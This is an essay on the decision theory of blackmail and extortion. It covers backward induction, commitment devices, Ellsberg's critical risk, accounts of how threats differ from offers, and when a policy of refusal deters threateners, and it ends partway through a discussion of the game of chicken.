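# Does Resistance to Blackmail Depend on Human Psychology, or Does It Apply to Any Agent?

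## The question and the basic structure of a threat

In decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), blackmail commonly means extortion by threat. One agent, the threatener, announces that it will harm another, the target, unless the target hands something over or does as it is told. More narrowly, blackmail means a threat to reveal a secret. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion*, an index of posts on a forum whose members have argued about the subject since about 2010, treats extortion as the more general concept. The threats that raise a puzzle for decision theory are those that would also harm the threatener if carried out. For example, a kidnapper who kills a hostage loses the only thing he could exchange for a ransom.

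A common rule of thumb is not to give in to blackmail or negotiate with terrorists. The rule seems odd because someone who has already been threatened can often reduce their loss by giving in, yet the rule tells them to risk the larger loss. Either the rule reflects the human dislike of being pushed around, or it follows from the structure of the decision and would hold for any agent that chooses actions by their consequences.

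On the psychological account, decision theory does not need the concept of blackmail. People react to rudeness and insults in ways that generally protect them, although they do not work out the benefit each time. The sense of being blackmailed may be a similar reaction, the way the verdict "do not cooperate here" feels to a person who cannot inspect the calculation behind it. If so, the rule "refuse blackmail" adds little, because the hard part is telling blackmail from ordinary trade, and people have already done that by intuition before they apply the rule.

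A related view treats refusal as a policy. Someone who refuses a threat accepts a loss now so that others will expect them to refuse, either from having seen them do it or from being able to predict it. This often works with humans. But people have both resisted blackmail and terrorism and given in to them, and the wiser choice depended on what they stood to lose in each case. On this view, refusal is a useful policy for dealing with humans, based on a human-made category that is not fundamental to decision theory.

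The opposing view accepts most of this but denies that it is specific to humans. Anything whose behaviour others can anticipate can accept a loss to make exploiting it not worthwhile, and evolution seems to have produced this strategy even in creatures that cannot reason about threats, such as poisonous frogs. However, a refusal can deter only a threatener that can foresee it, so the policy works against threateners with a reasonably accurate picture of the target and may be useless against the rest.

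The disagreement runs together three questions that could have different answers:

- Can threats arise between agents of any kind, or only between creatures with something like fear and pride?
- Does refusing them pay for any agent?
- Can the structure alone (who can do what, and what each outcome is worth to whom) tell a threat from an offer, without help from a human sense of what is normal or fair?

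For instance, threats might be possible between any two agents, while the benefit of refusing them might depend on facts about threateners that are true in human societies but not elsewhere. Whether threats require human minds is the easiest of these questions to make progress on, because we can model a threat as a game and solve it.

### A threat as a game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result of each agent's choice depends on what the others choose. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann sets out the order of moves in a single encounter. First, the threatener decides whether to make a threat and how much to demand. The target then gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it.

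Three quantities are enough to describe the stakes: the demand D, the harm H to the target if the threat is carried out, and the cost C to the threatener of carrying it out. All three are greater than zero, and D is smaller than H, since nobody would pay more than H to avoid the harm. Both sides measure their gains and losses against the default, which is the outcome if nobody had made a threat. Philosophers disagree about what determines the default, but in this game it is the branch where the threatener stays silent.

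| Course of events | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | +D | −D |
| Threat, refusal, punishment | −C | −H |
| Threat, refusal, no punishment | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction. They first work out what the agent making the last move would do, then turn to the move before it, which is made by an agent who can foresee that result.

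If the target refuses, the threatener moves last and can either punish, for a payoff of −C, or let the matter drop, for a payoff of 0. Punishment will not bring the money in at that point, so a threatener that picks the better outcome at each moment lets the matter drop. The target can foresee this, and since complying costs D and refusing costs nothing, the target refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal in turn, so it gains nothing by making the threat. If making the threat takes any effort, the threatener is better off not making it.

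So the threat is empty, and the argument for this does not rely on courage or indignation. A threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out should not succeed in a one-off encounter between two agents that know each other's payoffs, choose the best available outcome at every step, and know this about each other.

Much of the later dispute arises because the game has more than one Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. In one, the threatener plans to threaten and to punish any refusal, and the target plans to comply. The threatener collects D, and the target would suffer H if it refused. In another, the target plans to refuse any threat and the threatener makes none. Backward induction rules out the extortionate equilibrium only on the assumption that the threatener would reconsider when faced with an actual refusal.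 If the threatener cannot reconsider, backward induction no longer rules it out.

A commitment is anything that fixes in advance what an agent will do, so that the agent no longer chooses by what is best at the moment. If the threatener has committed itself to punishing refusal and the target knows it, the outcome in the last row of the table is no longer possible. The target now compares a loss of D with a loss of H, and since D is smaller, it pays. The threatener gains by giving up one of its own options, and never has to bear the cost C. This argument does not involve emotions either, and a machine on a timer could make the commitment more convincingly than an angry man could.

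### How a costly threat becomes believable

The classic treatment of this problem comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American records of the Vietnam War. In March 1959 he was a young economist at Harvard, giving six public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". In a letter that The Harvard Crimson printed as *Berlin Revisited*, he insisted that all six were an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining, whatever they seemed to imply about that week's news.

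In his lecture, Ellsberg used the example of a bank robbery in New York the December before, which Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note. She claimed in the note that the glass held acid and that she had two men in the bank, and threatened to throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with banknotes. He handed over $3,420.

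By backward induction, the teller should have refused to pay. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economics writer Tim Harford, explains that once he refused, the woman's best option was to pick up her glass and try another bank, since throwing acid would only have earned her a longer prison sentence. When the police caught her at a second robbery, the glass contained tap water. Harford gives two reasons why the teller paid anyway. The money was not his, so he lost little by complying. And a grandmother who robs banks is already behaving unusually, so he could not safely assume that she would act sensibly.

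Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed version of the lecture of 10 March, generalises from such cases. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept that choice or punish the victim. Threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener or is irrational, and the threatener's whole problem is to make the threat plausible enough anyway. Ellsberg lists four techniques for doing this, each of which undermines a different step of the backward induction.

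A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, so that it can't let the matter drop. It can put up a forfeit, something it will lose if it backs down. Once the forfeit is worth more than C, the threatener loses less by punishing a refusal than by backing down, so it will rationally choose to punish. It can also leave the victim unsure whether punishing would be rational. The target in the table knows that punishment is a net loss to the threatener, but real targets often have to guess. Baumann points out that members of the mafia may gain respect and authority by going through with a threat, so what looks like a loss to outsiders may be a benefit to them. Finally, the threatener can appear to be irrational or actually be so. Ellsberg's example of actual irrationality was Hitler. The target then can't count on the threatener to make a sensible last move.

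Binding and forfeits are available to any agent, human or not, that can sign an enforceable contract or modify itself, because they work by changing the options or the payoffs. Uncertainty about payoffs requires only that agents not be fully transparent to one another. Feigned madness depends most on the human setting. It works because people have met others who really do act against their own interest, so it would fail in a population of agents known never to do so.

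Commitment devices also vary with the situation. Baumann notes that a threatener may carry out part of a threat to show that it is serious, but only if the harm can be inflicted in stages. He also notes that a threat is hard to make convincing if it can be carried out only long after the conflict has ended. Targets can use similar devices. A target who publicly announces that she will never pay risks her reputation if she later does, and Baumann interprets the declared American policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands as this kind of commitment.

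### Ellsberg's critical risk

The teller only had to think it likely enough that the liquid was acid, and Ellsberg's main contribution to the theory was to say how likely. Casselman illustrates this with numbers for the damage to the victim: 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and the threatener punishes him. If p is the probability of punishment after a refusal, the expected damage from resisting is 100 × p, which equals the damage from complying when p is one in five. The victim does better to comply if p is higher than that and to resist if it is lower.

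Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. It equals D/H in the table above, the demand divided by the harm. A threatener only has to raise the target's estimate of p above D/H, so punishment need not be certain or even likely. The threatener can lower the threshold by demanding less or threatening something worse. The teller is an extreme case because D was close to zero for him personally and H was having acid thrown in his face, so even a very small p was enough to make him comply. Harford mentions that banks responded with locks, alarms and other systems that staff could not override, which takes the decision to comply away from the teller.

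Ellsberg (1960) uses the same quantity to analyze nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper drawn from the same lectures. In his example, the Soviet leadership is deciding whether to launch a surprise attack or wait. Waiting is better if the United States is not about to strike, and striking may be better if it is. The critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which the Soviet leaders would be indifferent between the two. If A is the advantage of waiting when no attack is coming, and B is the advantage of striking first when one is, the critical risk is A/(A + B). In the blackmail game, A is what refusal saves when the threat is idle, which is D, and B is what compliance saves when the threat is real, which is H − D, so the critical risk is again D/H.

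Ellsberg used the critical risk to judge military plans. If American missiles were easy to destroy on the ground, striking first would be far better for the Soviet side than striking second. The critical risk would then be low, and an ambiguous radar signal might be enough to start a war. Putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos would raise the critical risk. Any target of a threat can likewise raise its critical risk by reducing the harm that the threatener could do, or it can look for reasons to think punishment improbable.

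The calculation assumes little about the agent beyond what Ellsberg, following the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, called utilities, which are numbers that reflect an agent's preferences among gambles as well as among guaranteed outcomes. Any agent with consistent preferences of this sort has a critical risk, whatever it is made of. Because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, however, Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is ultimately an art and outside the scope of logic. His simple scheme also takes p as given, although a real target has to infer it from what the threatener does. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, a later paper on crises under mutually assured destruction, addresses this gap by modelling bargaining in steps between sides with incomplete information, which gives critical risk a better game-theoretic basis.

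### Alice and Bob

In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob in exchange for not pressing it.

If Bob pays, he keeps $9,000 and Alice has $11,000. If he refuses and Alice presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. If he refuses and she does not press it, each still has $10,000. Pressing the button after a refusal would therefore cost Alice $500. If Bob is sure that she will then choose whichever option leaves her with more money, he can safely refuse.

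Suppose he is not sure whether she will press, and puts the probability at p. Refusing then leaves him with $10,000 × (1 − p) on average, while paying leaves him with a certain $9,000, so he does better to pay if p exceeds 10%. At 5%, refusing leaves him with an average of $9,500 and he should refuse, but at 20% the average falls to $8,000 and he should pay. Alice, in turn, has to estimate how likely Bob is to give in.

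Alice could easily get past 10%. Suppose she deposits $600 with a third party, who will keep the money if Bob refuses and she fails to press. After a refusal, she would have $9,500 if she pressed and $9,400 if she did not, so she would press. If Bob learns of the deposit in time and has not made a similar arrangement of his own, he pays, and Alice gets her $600 back.

The 10% threshold depends on the payoffs. A demand for $5,000 would raise it to 50%, and a demand for $100 would lower it to 1%. If Bob minds ruin more than the dollar figures suggest, he should give in at a lower probability. For example, if the value of his money rose only with its square root, the threshold would fall to about 5%. The threshold rises if giving in encourages others to make threats, because, as Baumann stresses, the cost may then be much more than the sum demanded. If Bob expects that paying Alice will bring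 two more demands of $1,000, and he would pay both, giving in costs $3,000 and the threshold is 30%.

Baumann then gives Bob a button too, one that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, the situation is the same as one in which he has no button and hers costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (on paper, since he owns only $10,000). Bob's critical risk falls slightly, to about 9%, because refusing has become more dangerous for him. But punishing him now costs Alice five times as much, so her $600 deposit would no longer make her press. Bob's retaliation also has to be credible. Once his money is gone, pressing his button only adds to his losses, so backward induction counts against his counterthreat just as it did against her threat.

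Alice's threat resembles an offer in one respect. Once she is committed to pressing the button if Bob refuses, a payment of $1,000 leaves both of them better off than a refusal would. Bob has $9,000 instead of nothing, and Alice has $11,000 instead of $9,500. Two people haggling over the sale of a house are in the same position, since a deal benefits both and they have to settle the price. Baumann therefore treats the payoff structure of extortion as equivalent to that of bargaining over gains from trade. Alice differs from a seller because Bob would have been better off if she had never approached him, but that comparison depends on an outcome that is no longer available when he has to choose.

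## What separates a threat from an offer

Suppose Bob keeps his $10,000 in a shed that accidentally catches fire. Carol has the only hose nearby and will put the fire out for $1,000. Bob can pay her and keep $9,000, or refuse and lose everything. Alice's threat to press her button gave him the same two outcomes. If Bob refuses every proposal to "pay me or lose everything", he may deter Alice, but he will lose his savings in the fire. A policy of refusal is worth having only if he can apply it to Alice and not to Carol.

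The wording of a proposal doesn't show whether it is a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion describes the basic form of a conditional threat, in which one party claims that it will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. An ordinary offer has the same form. For example, a robber and a drug company could both present someone with the choice "your money or your life".

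The payoffs are not much more help in telling a threat from an offer, as Baumann's comparison of extortion with bargaining suggested. In the law review article *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, Russell Hardin reaches a similar result for some kinds of blackmail by considering only how each party ranks the outcomes.

The obvious difference between Alice and Carol is the default, since Bob would have had $10,000 without Alice but nothing without Carol. But once Alice has made her threat, Bob can't bring about the world in which she kept quiet, just as he can't bring about one in which a stranger pays the $1,000 for him. It is not clear why the first world should count for more than the second.

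One reply is that some unreachable worlds matter more than others. Alice might not have threatened Bob if she had expected him to refuse, but no reputation of Bob's would have produced the generous stranger. So the default may matter because it depends on how Bob chooses. This still leaves open how to identify the default and how an agent should reason about a world it knows isn't actual.

### Comparing the outcome with the default

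Stuart Armstrong, who has written several LessWrong posts on blackmail, sets out one test in *extortion and trade negotiations*. The moves are the same as in Baumann's game, and Armstrong calls the result extortion if four conditions hold:

- The target's surrender is the best outcome for the threatener.
- Surrender is worse for the target than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than dropping it, and worse than the default.
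- The carried-out threat is worse for the target than the default.

Alice's threat meets all four conditions. Carol's proposal doesn't, because a refusal leaves Bob with the burnt shed he would have had anyway. Ordinary haggling doesn't either. Buyers and sellers often threaten to walk away, but if one of them does, both are back where they started. Armstrong adds that fairness plays no part in the test. People can extort fair treatment, and under some choices of default, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion.

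The test works as long as both sides agree on the default, and often they don't. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as making threats. Armstrong suggests that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and almost nothing would count as extortion compared with that.

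Pay disputes raise the same difficulty. A union can treat the company's long-standing pay as the default, while managers in a declining industry can argue that the default is a profitable company. Negotiators also try to change what counts as the default. A general's envoy may say that he personally accepts the terms but can't be sure of controlling the army when it arrives. He presents the harm as something that will happen by itself, and meeting his demand as the way to prevent it.

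In Armstrong's hardest example, one person has food, another has water, and both will die if they don't trade. If the default is that both die, any trade that keeps them alive counts as a gain, however lopsided the terms. If the default is a trade just large enough to save both, holding out for more begins to look like extortion. It is odd to treat both dying as what would have happened otherwise, since neither person would ever let it happen.

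A similar dispute arose in the comments on Armstrong's later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. The post uses "brinkmanship" to mean threatening to blow up a deal unless the terms improve, and one reader gave Walmart's hard bargaining with suppliers as an example. Someone replied that a small supplier with only one possible buyer will go out of business without the contract, so "I won't buy from you" amounts to "I will ruin you". Another reader objected that Walmart loses nothing by turning down one supplier if it can find another. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether the default included the supplier's existing business.

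### Asking who gains from a reputation for refusing

The counterfactual account changes only what the person making the threat or offer believes. The target of extortion does better if others know that it will refuse, whereas in trade it does better if others know that it will accept. If Alice and Carol both know that Bob never pays, Alice has no reason to threaten him, but Carol has no reason to bring her hose, so he loses her help.

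The default can still matter to an agent after a threat has made it unreachable. A reputation for refusing threats would have brought the default about, so an agent that chooses among policies, and not only among the acts now open to it, has a reason to care about the default.

The account also distinguishes between cases that give the target the same choice. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and will turn it down for $10. If he plays it loud because he likes it that way, he would do so even if nobody paid him, so the $10 is a fair price for a real concession. If he plays it only to collect the money, he would stop once he knew that nobody would pay.

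However, the target often can't tell which kind of neighbour it has, and the neighbour has reason to mislead it. He can claim to love loud music, or even cultivate the taste so that his threat becomes a true offer. The target can then ask whether he would have cultivated the taste without expecting to be paid, but that is harder to find out than whether he likes the music now.

The account also fails to draw a single line between threats and trade. Suppose a seller commits to a price that gives him 90% of the gains from a sale. The buyer would like a reputation for refusing that price but accepting a moderate one. Under the account, then, each price must be judged separately, and greedy bargaining is grouped with extortion. This may be the right result for an agent deciding what to refuse. If so, "refuse threats" is part of bargaining well rather than a separate rule.

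The counterfactual account also gives a strange answer when a threatener has many targets. Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets, who can use one target's resistance to show the other nineteen that he is serious. A shopkeeper with a firm reputation for refusing may therefore have his shop burned down anyway, and would have done better with a reputation for paying. Under the counterfactual account, he and the racketeer are trading. A defender of the account could avoid this result by asking what would happen if all twenty shopkeepers had a reputation for refusing, but a single shopkeeper doesn't control what the other nineteen do.

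### Asking what the other party ought to do

Philosophers mostly approach the distinction through Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, one person coerces another if he aims to keep her from doing something, credibly tells her that he will make doing it worse for her, and she refrains partly to avoid that. This definition applies only if she gives in, so a target who is still deciding can't use it to decide. She can still use its comparison with a baseline, the philosophers' term for the default. If the branch of the proposal she likes less would leave her below the baseline, she is facing a threat.

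Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", where "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. These two meanings lead to different answers in his best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

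Michael Gorr replied that if preferences determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer when the two baselines differ, they should also do so when the baselines agree. But people can want almost anything of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* report that Gorr accepts that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith watching television, Smith coerces Jones by proposing to stop for a fee. An agent that used Gorr's test to decide what to refuse would have to turn down any proposal to stop an activity it disliked enough.

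Others have looked for a baseline that involves no moral judgement. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Harry Frankfurt's point that prediction alone is not enough. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's own contribution. On this test the merchant is making an offer, because there would be no goods without him, and the slave owner is making a threat, because there would be no beating without him.

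The subtraction baseline also fits the original meaning of "blackmail". According to Hardin, English people living near the Scottish border paid Scottish chieftains a tribute, often in cattle or labour, to be safe from raids. A chieftain who kept other raiders away was selling a service, but one who charged for protection from his own men was extorting, because without him there would have been no raids.

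But the subtraction baseline doesn't account for duties to help. Stephen White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines someone who refuses to investigate a jewel theft unless the owner pays $1,000. A private investigator may make this demand, but a police detective may not, because investigating is already the detective's job. If either were absent, the theft would go uninvestigated, so the subtraction baseline gives the same result for both. White thinks the detective's demand is wrong because it makes the owner responsible for ensuring that the detective does what he ought to do anyway.

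On moralised views, a proposal is coercive only if it is morally illegitimate. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* sets out the main objections to these views. They may be circular, since people often call an act wrong because it is coercive. They also do not easily account for legitimate force. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone but has every right to do so.

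These philosophers mostly wanted to know when pressure excuses a person or invalidates her consent. Whether she should give in is a different question, and an answer to one may not apply to the other.

### The same cases under each account

In the table, a "yes" in a column means the case counts as a threat by that column's test. The moral column follows common opinion, so it is the most open to dispute.

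| Case | Does refusal leave the target below the default? | Would a reputation for refusing help? | Does the proposer owe the target better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by asks $1,000 to save a drowning child | Yes, if he would otherwise have saved the child | Yes, if he would then save the child unpaid | Yes |
| A photographer sells a couple the pictures of their affair | Yes, if he would otherwise have kept them private | Yes, if he took them in order to sell them to the couple | Disputed |
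| A Baron buys a sandal only to resell it at a high price | Yes, if the buyer would have found it herself | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not |
| A state threatens thieves with prison | Yes | Rarely, for a single thief | No |

Suppose the drowning child's father can't swim, and a passer-by demands money to save the child. If the default is that the passer-by does nothing, the child drowns, so he is selling a rescue, as Carol did. Most people would still call it extortion, because they expect anyone who can swim to jump in. If he would have jumped in had he not thought of charging, his demand leaves the father worse off, and a reputation for refusing to pay would get the child rescued for free. If he doesn't care whether the child lives, the same demand is an offer, and the child drowns if the father refuses.

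The moral account gives the same answer for both men, since both ought to save the child. That is a weakness if the father wants to know what to do, because he should pay the indifferent man even if the man is behaving abominably.

*extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who asks a couple for money to suppress pictures of their affair. Whether this looks like blackmail depends on how he came to take the pictures. If he followed the couple to get them, he looks like a blackmailer. If the couple happened to be in the background of another shot, he may be charging for the trouble of suppressing it. He may also have chosen to work where affairs are common. Or he may not have planned this, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living, so only those who work in such places are left.

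That last version is difficult for the counterfactual account. The photographer isn't responding to this couple, so their reputation makes no difference to him. If couples in general refused to pay, photographers like him would go out of business, so a refusal helps future couples but not the two people in the picture.

If a newspaper would pay $5,000 for the pictures, the photographer loses nothing by publishing them, and he is only asking the couple to outbid the newspaper. Hardin argues that where the press may lawfully buy such material, a ban on blackmail can hurt the target by removing their only way to regain control of the information.

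The photographer's case is hard to explain on moral accounts because he may be free to publish. Mitchell Berman (2010) observes in *Blackmail* that a threat is ordinarily permissible if the threatened act is permissible, and impermissible if it is not. He calls the first kind of threat bargaining and the second extortion. Blackmail over secrets is an exception because the threat seems wrong even when disclosure would be permissible.

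One repair is to treat the proposal itself as the wrong. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) discusses James Shaw's version of this view, using the case of Oscar Wilde and a blackmailer named Allen. On Shaw's view, Allen wronged Wilde by trying to take over a decision that was Wilde's to make, even if Wilde had no right to keep the information private. This explains the intuition that Allen wronged Wilde, but it doesn't settle whether Wilde should pay.

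The Baron comes from a comic story by Armstrong that LessWrong lists among its posts on blackmail. A Countess owns the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron has no use for the right sandal, but he hurries to buy it so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. The purchase makes sense only if she pays him, and she would prefer that he couldn't make it. His plan fits a natural definition of blackmail, but that definition also covers any dealer who buys stock with one customer in mind.

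In the story, the Countess has seen the sandal in the shop and could have bought it herself, so the Baron makes her worse off. If she had a reputation for refusing his price, he would have stayed out of the shop. If she had never known of the shop, he would be doing her a service by finding the sandal.

He later commits himself to accepting no less than 20 pieces of silver by arranging for his prize kangaroo to be killed if he takes less. By then he has spent 19.98, so he would still profit at 19.99, and the commitment looks like a way to get a higher price from the Countess. Then he decides that his real costs were at least 200, and 20 looks like a bargain. But those costs are sunk, and the Countess faces the same commitment as before.

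Criminal law meets all of Armstrong's conditions if the default is that a thief steals and nobody punishes him. The state does best if he obeys, he would rather steal unpunished, and prison is expensive for the state and bad for him. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists criminal prosecution among the "legitimate" threats that blur the distinction. An agent that refused everything meeting Armstrong's conditions would have to defy the law or keep a list of organisations whose threats it would obey anyway.

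The counterfactual account gives the answer most people want in this case, but its reasoning is awkward because it also applies to a racketeer. A thief gains little from a reputation for ignoring the law, since the state will imprison him anyway to deter others. A racketeer with twenty shopkeepers has the same reason to punish one who refuses to pay. Only the moral account separates the state from the racketeer directly, by holding that people ought not to steal and that the state may punish them if they do.

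The same problem arises between Alice and Bob. Suppose the default is a world in which Alice extorts Bob without resistance, leaving her with $11,000 and him with $9,000. Bob vows to press his own button if she presses hers. If she leaves him alone, she has $10,000, and if both buttons are pressed, she has $7,500. Both are worse for her than the default, and retaliating would cost Bob money too. By Armstrong's conditions, Bob is extorting Alice. His vow counts as self-defence only if the default is a world in which she doesn't threaten him, and the payoffs alone give us no reason to choose that default.

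### Whether the default has to be a human one

If the default depends on what people ought to do, the distinction between threats and offers will vary with moral and legal rules. Hardin's example is plea bargaining, in which an American prosecutor reduces the charges if the accused accepts a penalty. Courts in many places allow this, but Hardin suggests that it might count as blackmail if it were illegal. The prosecutor and the accused would exchange the same things for the same reasons in either case, so an agent that had never learned the local rules could not tell whether the bargain was blackmail.

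But an agent can use those rules without sharing them. To decide whether to refuse, it needs to predict how others would behave if they expected a refusal, and norms are evidence about that. The father at the pond benefits from knowing that most people feel bound to save a child, whether or not he feels bound himself. Even an agent without any moral sense could learn human norms as it learns other facts. Of the three accounts, the counterfactual one therefore seems the best guide to refusal, despite its trouble with threateners who have an audience, and it is also the least tied to human psychology.

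Prediction alone can't separate a threat from an offer when each side's behaviour depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose the food owner and the water owner both refuse extortion as a policy, but one thinks an even split is the default and the other thinks the person who walked further should get more. Each sees the other's opening demand as an attempt to take what was already theirs. Both refuse and die, though they would have survived if both had accepted the same rule. This can happen without anger or pride, so two machines with the same policies would fail in the same way.

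This supports Armstrong's suggestion that settling on some default matters more than finding the right one, because people can adjust their plans to a default once they know it. Similarly, drivers who share a road need to agree on a side, though nothing about roads makes the left side correct. Agents in general would then need a default, but which one they settled on would depend on their history.

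Some defaults may also be preferable for reasons that don't depend on human taste. One proposal is to assign rights so that agents waste as little as possible on improving their bargaining positions. The Baron spends time and money racing to the shop for a sandal the Countess could have bought herself, so a rule against such purchases would prevent that waste. But perhaps nobody knows in advance which assignment is efficient. In 1962, with American missiles in Turkey, it was far from obvious that the missiles in Cuba wouldn't stay, though that is easy to say now.

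Every default favours somebody, so each party has a reason to push for the one that suits it, whereas drivers have no reason to disagree about which side of the road to use. Sometimes no outsider can settle the dispute. Armstrong's later post describes the Cold War superpowers as caught in a contest that neither could leave and that had no clear default. He concludes that extortion and hard bargaining were essentially the same thing between them. A policy of refusing threats would have given either government little guidance, because the two disagreed about which of them was making the threat.

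## When a policy of refusing deters threats

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the default, so that her demand is clearly a threat. Bob can decide whether to pay by comparing his critical risk with the probability that she will press her button. Alice must make a similar calculation before she threatens him, and a policy of refusing can protect Bob only by deterring her from making the threat.

Let q be the probability that Bob pays. If Alice has committed to punishing a refusal, she gains the demand D with probability q and bears the cost C with probability 1 − q. Her average gain from the threat is qD − (1 − q)C, which is positive only if q is greater than C/(C + D). With a demand of $1,000 and a cost of $500, the threshold is one third. If Bob pays half the time, Alice gains $250 on average. If he pays one time in five, she loses $200 on average and would do better not to threaten him.

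Alice's threshold doesn't depend on the harm to Bob, so a more frightening threat doesn't change how often he has to pay to make threatening him worthwhile. A larger demand lowers her threshold (to 9% if she asks for $5,000) but also raises Bob's critical risk.

The formula applies only to committed threats. Alice loses nothing if she bluffs and Bob refuses, so bluffing is worthwhile if there is even a tiny chance he will pay. A policy of refusing won't deter bluffs, but they don't harm someone who refuses.

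### Four conditions for deterrence

Alice's calculation would be the same if Bob were a machine that refused every demand. But his policy of refusing deters her only if she responds to incentives, can learn or predict the policy, can tell him from other targets, and would lose by carrying out the threat.

Suppose 100 people with buttons like Alice's come across Bob one after another. All of them can commit themselves, and Bob starts each encounter with $10,000. If they know he always pays, they all threaten him and he loses $100,000 in total. If they know he always refuses, nobody threatens him and he loses nothing.

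Suppose some of the 100 threaten and punish regardless of what they expect Bob to do. Each of them costs him $10,000 if he refuses. With five, refusing costs $50,000, half as much as paying everybody. With ten, refusing and paying cost the same, so refusal is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 90% of the threats. In general, the share of threats it fails to prevent must be less than D/H, Bob's critical risk.

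The second condition is that Alice can predict with high accuracy whether a target will pay. Suppose half of all targets always pay and the other half always refuse. If her predictions are right less than two thirds of the time, even a target who looks like a refuser has more than a one-in-three chance of paying. That is enough for her to threaten everybody, so refusing prevents no threats.

If Alice is more accurate than that, she threatens only the targets who look like payers. At 80% accuracy, she wrongly threatens one refuser in five, so refusers lose $2,000 on average, while payers lose only $800. Refusers do better only if she is right more than about 91% of the time, so her predictions must be very accurate but need not be perfect. The required accuracy is H/(H + D), which rises as the harm, H, grows relative to the demand, D.

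Alice may also know how common refusal is without knowing who refuses. If 60 targets in 100 pay, threatening one at random earns her $400 on average. If Bob switches from paying to refusing, the average falls to $385, so she still threatens him. At least 27 of the 60 payers have to switch before the threats stop, and until then each of them risks losing $10,000 for a benefit that all 100 will share. *Factors of extortion scenarios* therefore describes measures against extortion as a public goods problem, in which each agent would prefer that others take the measures. Governments face the same problem when kidnappers can't tell which hostages' governments pay ransoms.

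Finally, Alice's threshold depends on how much it costs her to punish Bob. If pressing the button cost her $50, her threshold would be under 5%, and if it cost her nothing, any chance of payment would be enough. If Bob is certain to retaliate with his own button, which raises Alice's cost to $2,500, her threshold rises to 71%. Some announcements that sound like threats leave the speaker better off when carried out. For example, a lender who will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage recovers her money by repossessing it, so a borrower's reputation for refusing won't stop her.

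### Giving in just rarely enough

Since Alice's threshold is one third, Bob can pay in slightly less than a third of cases, chosen at random, and threatening him will still lose her money on average. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) has a chapter on randomised promises and threats. Mikhail Samin applies the idea to the target's reply in the LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*.

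Samin starts from a rule in Eliezer Yudkowsky's fiction. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Suppose the second player considers $5 each fair. Rejecting anything lower encourages fair offers, but it wastes money whenever somebody makes a low offer. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second player accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 from that split, so he expects slightly less than the $5 he would have received by making a fair offer. Even an offer of $1 is accepted with a probability just under 5/9.

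Rejecting an offer under this rule is meant to remove the gain from making it. The second player doesn't need to be angry with the proposer, who may simply have a different idea of what is fair.

People already respond to unfair offers in a similar way, but they refuse more often than Yudkowsky's rule would. The reference page *Ultimatum Game* lists acceptance rates from one experimental paper: 96% for an offer of $5, 79% for $4, 45% for $3, 27% for $2 and 20% for $1. Yudkowsky's rule would accept $1 more than twice as often. Against these players, a proposer earns $4.80 on average by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4, and much less by offering $3 or less. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so offering them $4 earned the proposer $5.52 on average, more than offering $5.

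Samin extends the rule to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. For Samin, the fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

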